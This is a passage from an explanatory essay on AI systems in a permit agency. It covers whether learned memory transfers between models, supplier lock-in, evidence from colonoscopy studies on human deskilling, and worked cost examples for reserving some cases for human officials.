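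This dependence is smaller when another model can use the notes. When the two models in *Learning on the Job* read each other's memory, success rates rose by 0.224 for Mistral Large and 0.066 for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Tablan and colleagues, the gains differ mainly because the stronger model had more to pass on. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, while Mistral Large had solved 7 that Claude Sonnet 5 never did. With the other's memory, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at these tasks, though 7 tasks are too few to estimate Claude Sonnet 5's rate precisely.

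The rules probably transferred well because they were plain and gave exact values where they mattered. If the permit agency's notes were as plain and exact, it might spend $10,000 checking them with a new model instead of $60,000 rebuilding them. Its supplier could then charge only about $10,000 more than a rival.

Memory does not always transfer so easily between models. Tablan and colleagues cite the MemCollab study, in which one model's memory could make another perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes included shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote them. In Tablan and colleagues' own experiment, both models also used the same memory service, tools and documents.

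An agency that changes supplier may have to change all of these. Skill files are easy to move because several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, can load the same open format, but the skills may help less in the new harness. Li and colleagues' skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code but by only 11.1 points in OpenHands, another harness.

Some of what a system learns may not transfer to its replacement. An adapter's extra weights fit only one model, so the agency would have to train a new adapter. A contract may also let the supplier keep the notes. The agency would have to start a new track record for the replacement.

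### When supervisors stop doing the work

The official learned to judge permits by writing them. If she spends five years only signing the system's drafts, she may lose the ability to spot a bad one. The best evidence on this comes from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find polyps in the bowel by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, on a random schedule. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

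Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. When they worked with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was higher than without it but no higher than before they began using it.

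At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see almost twice as many patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the study didn't measure. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, a pattern that chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

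It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. If so, the AI affected their effort more than their ability. In a reply to published letters about the study, three of the researchers described it as a source of hypotheses that others should test.

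To find out whether doctors have lost a skill, researchers need to remove the AI permanently and see whether the doctors' performance recovers. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at three Norwegian clinics, where thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

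| | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After its removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI was removed differed measurably from its results before AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their study could have missed a modest loss. The inexperienced doctors also gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss.

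Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their unaided detection rates did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that growing experience could have affected it as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

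This evidence doesn't fully test what might happen to the permit official, because these doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves, while she might stop writing permits altogether. The Polish result does suggest that an advice-only rule might not protect her skill. The AI there only advised and the doctors kept all their authority, yet they still did worse when they had to work without the AI.

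### Reserving some cases for people

To keep officials in practice, the agency would have to keep the AI system out of some cases entirely. Requiring officials to sign the system's drafts wouldn't do this, since they can sign without working anything out. Reserving cases for officials gives them practice the system would otherwise get, which can make officials more skilled and the system less so.

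An example with invented numbers shows when this might be worthwhile. An agency issues 1,000 permits a year, and each bad one does $10,000 of harm. Officials and the system each get 2% of permits wrong. Officials catch 20% of the system's bad drafts if they write no permits themselves, and 40% if they write 100 a year between them.

If the system drafts every permit, it produces 20 bad drafts and 16 get through. If officials write 100 of the permits themselves, the system produces 18 bad drafts, of which 10.8 get through on average, and officials add 2 bad permits of their own. The number of bad permits issued falls from 16 to 12.8, which avoids $32,000 of harm. Writing a permit takes officials 4 hours longer than checking a draft, so the 100 permits cost an extra $24,000 at $60 an hour, leaving the agency with a net benefit of $8,000.

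If the system gets only 1% of its drafts wrong, reserving 100 permits reduces the number of bad permits from 8 to 7.4. That still costs $24,000 but avoids only $6,000 of harm. The case for reserving permits weakens as the system improves, unless the agency also wants staff who can take over when the system fails. An agency that relied on Fable 5 would have needed those staff for nineteen days in June 2026.

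The system needn't lose much from the arrangement. Its harness can save the officials' permits as worked examples, and it may learn more from these than from its own attempts. The agency has to choose the reserved cases carefully, because if it keeps only the hardest ones for people, new officials will have no easy ones to learn on.

It could also preserve practice without limiting the system. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. An official could write a permit for an old application and compare it with the one the agency issued. In the example, this would take 5 hours per exercise instead of 4 and produce no new permit, but the system could still handle every real case.

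They also recommend recording performance with and without AI separately. The agency could plant known mistakes in the drafts and compare the share caught by officials who still write permits with the share caught by officials who don't. If the shares are the same, reserving cases does not help officials' judgement, and the agency can decide on other grounds how much to let the system do.
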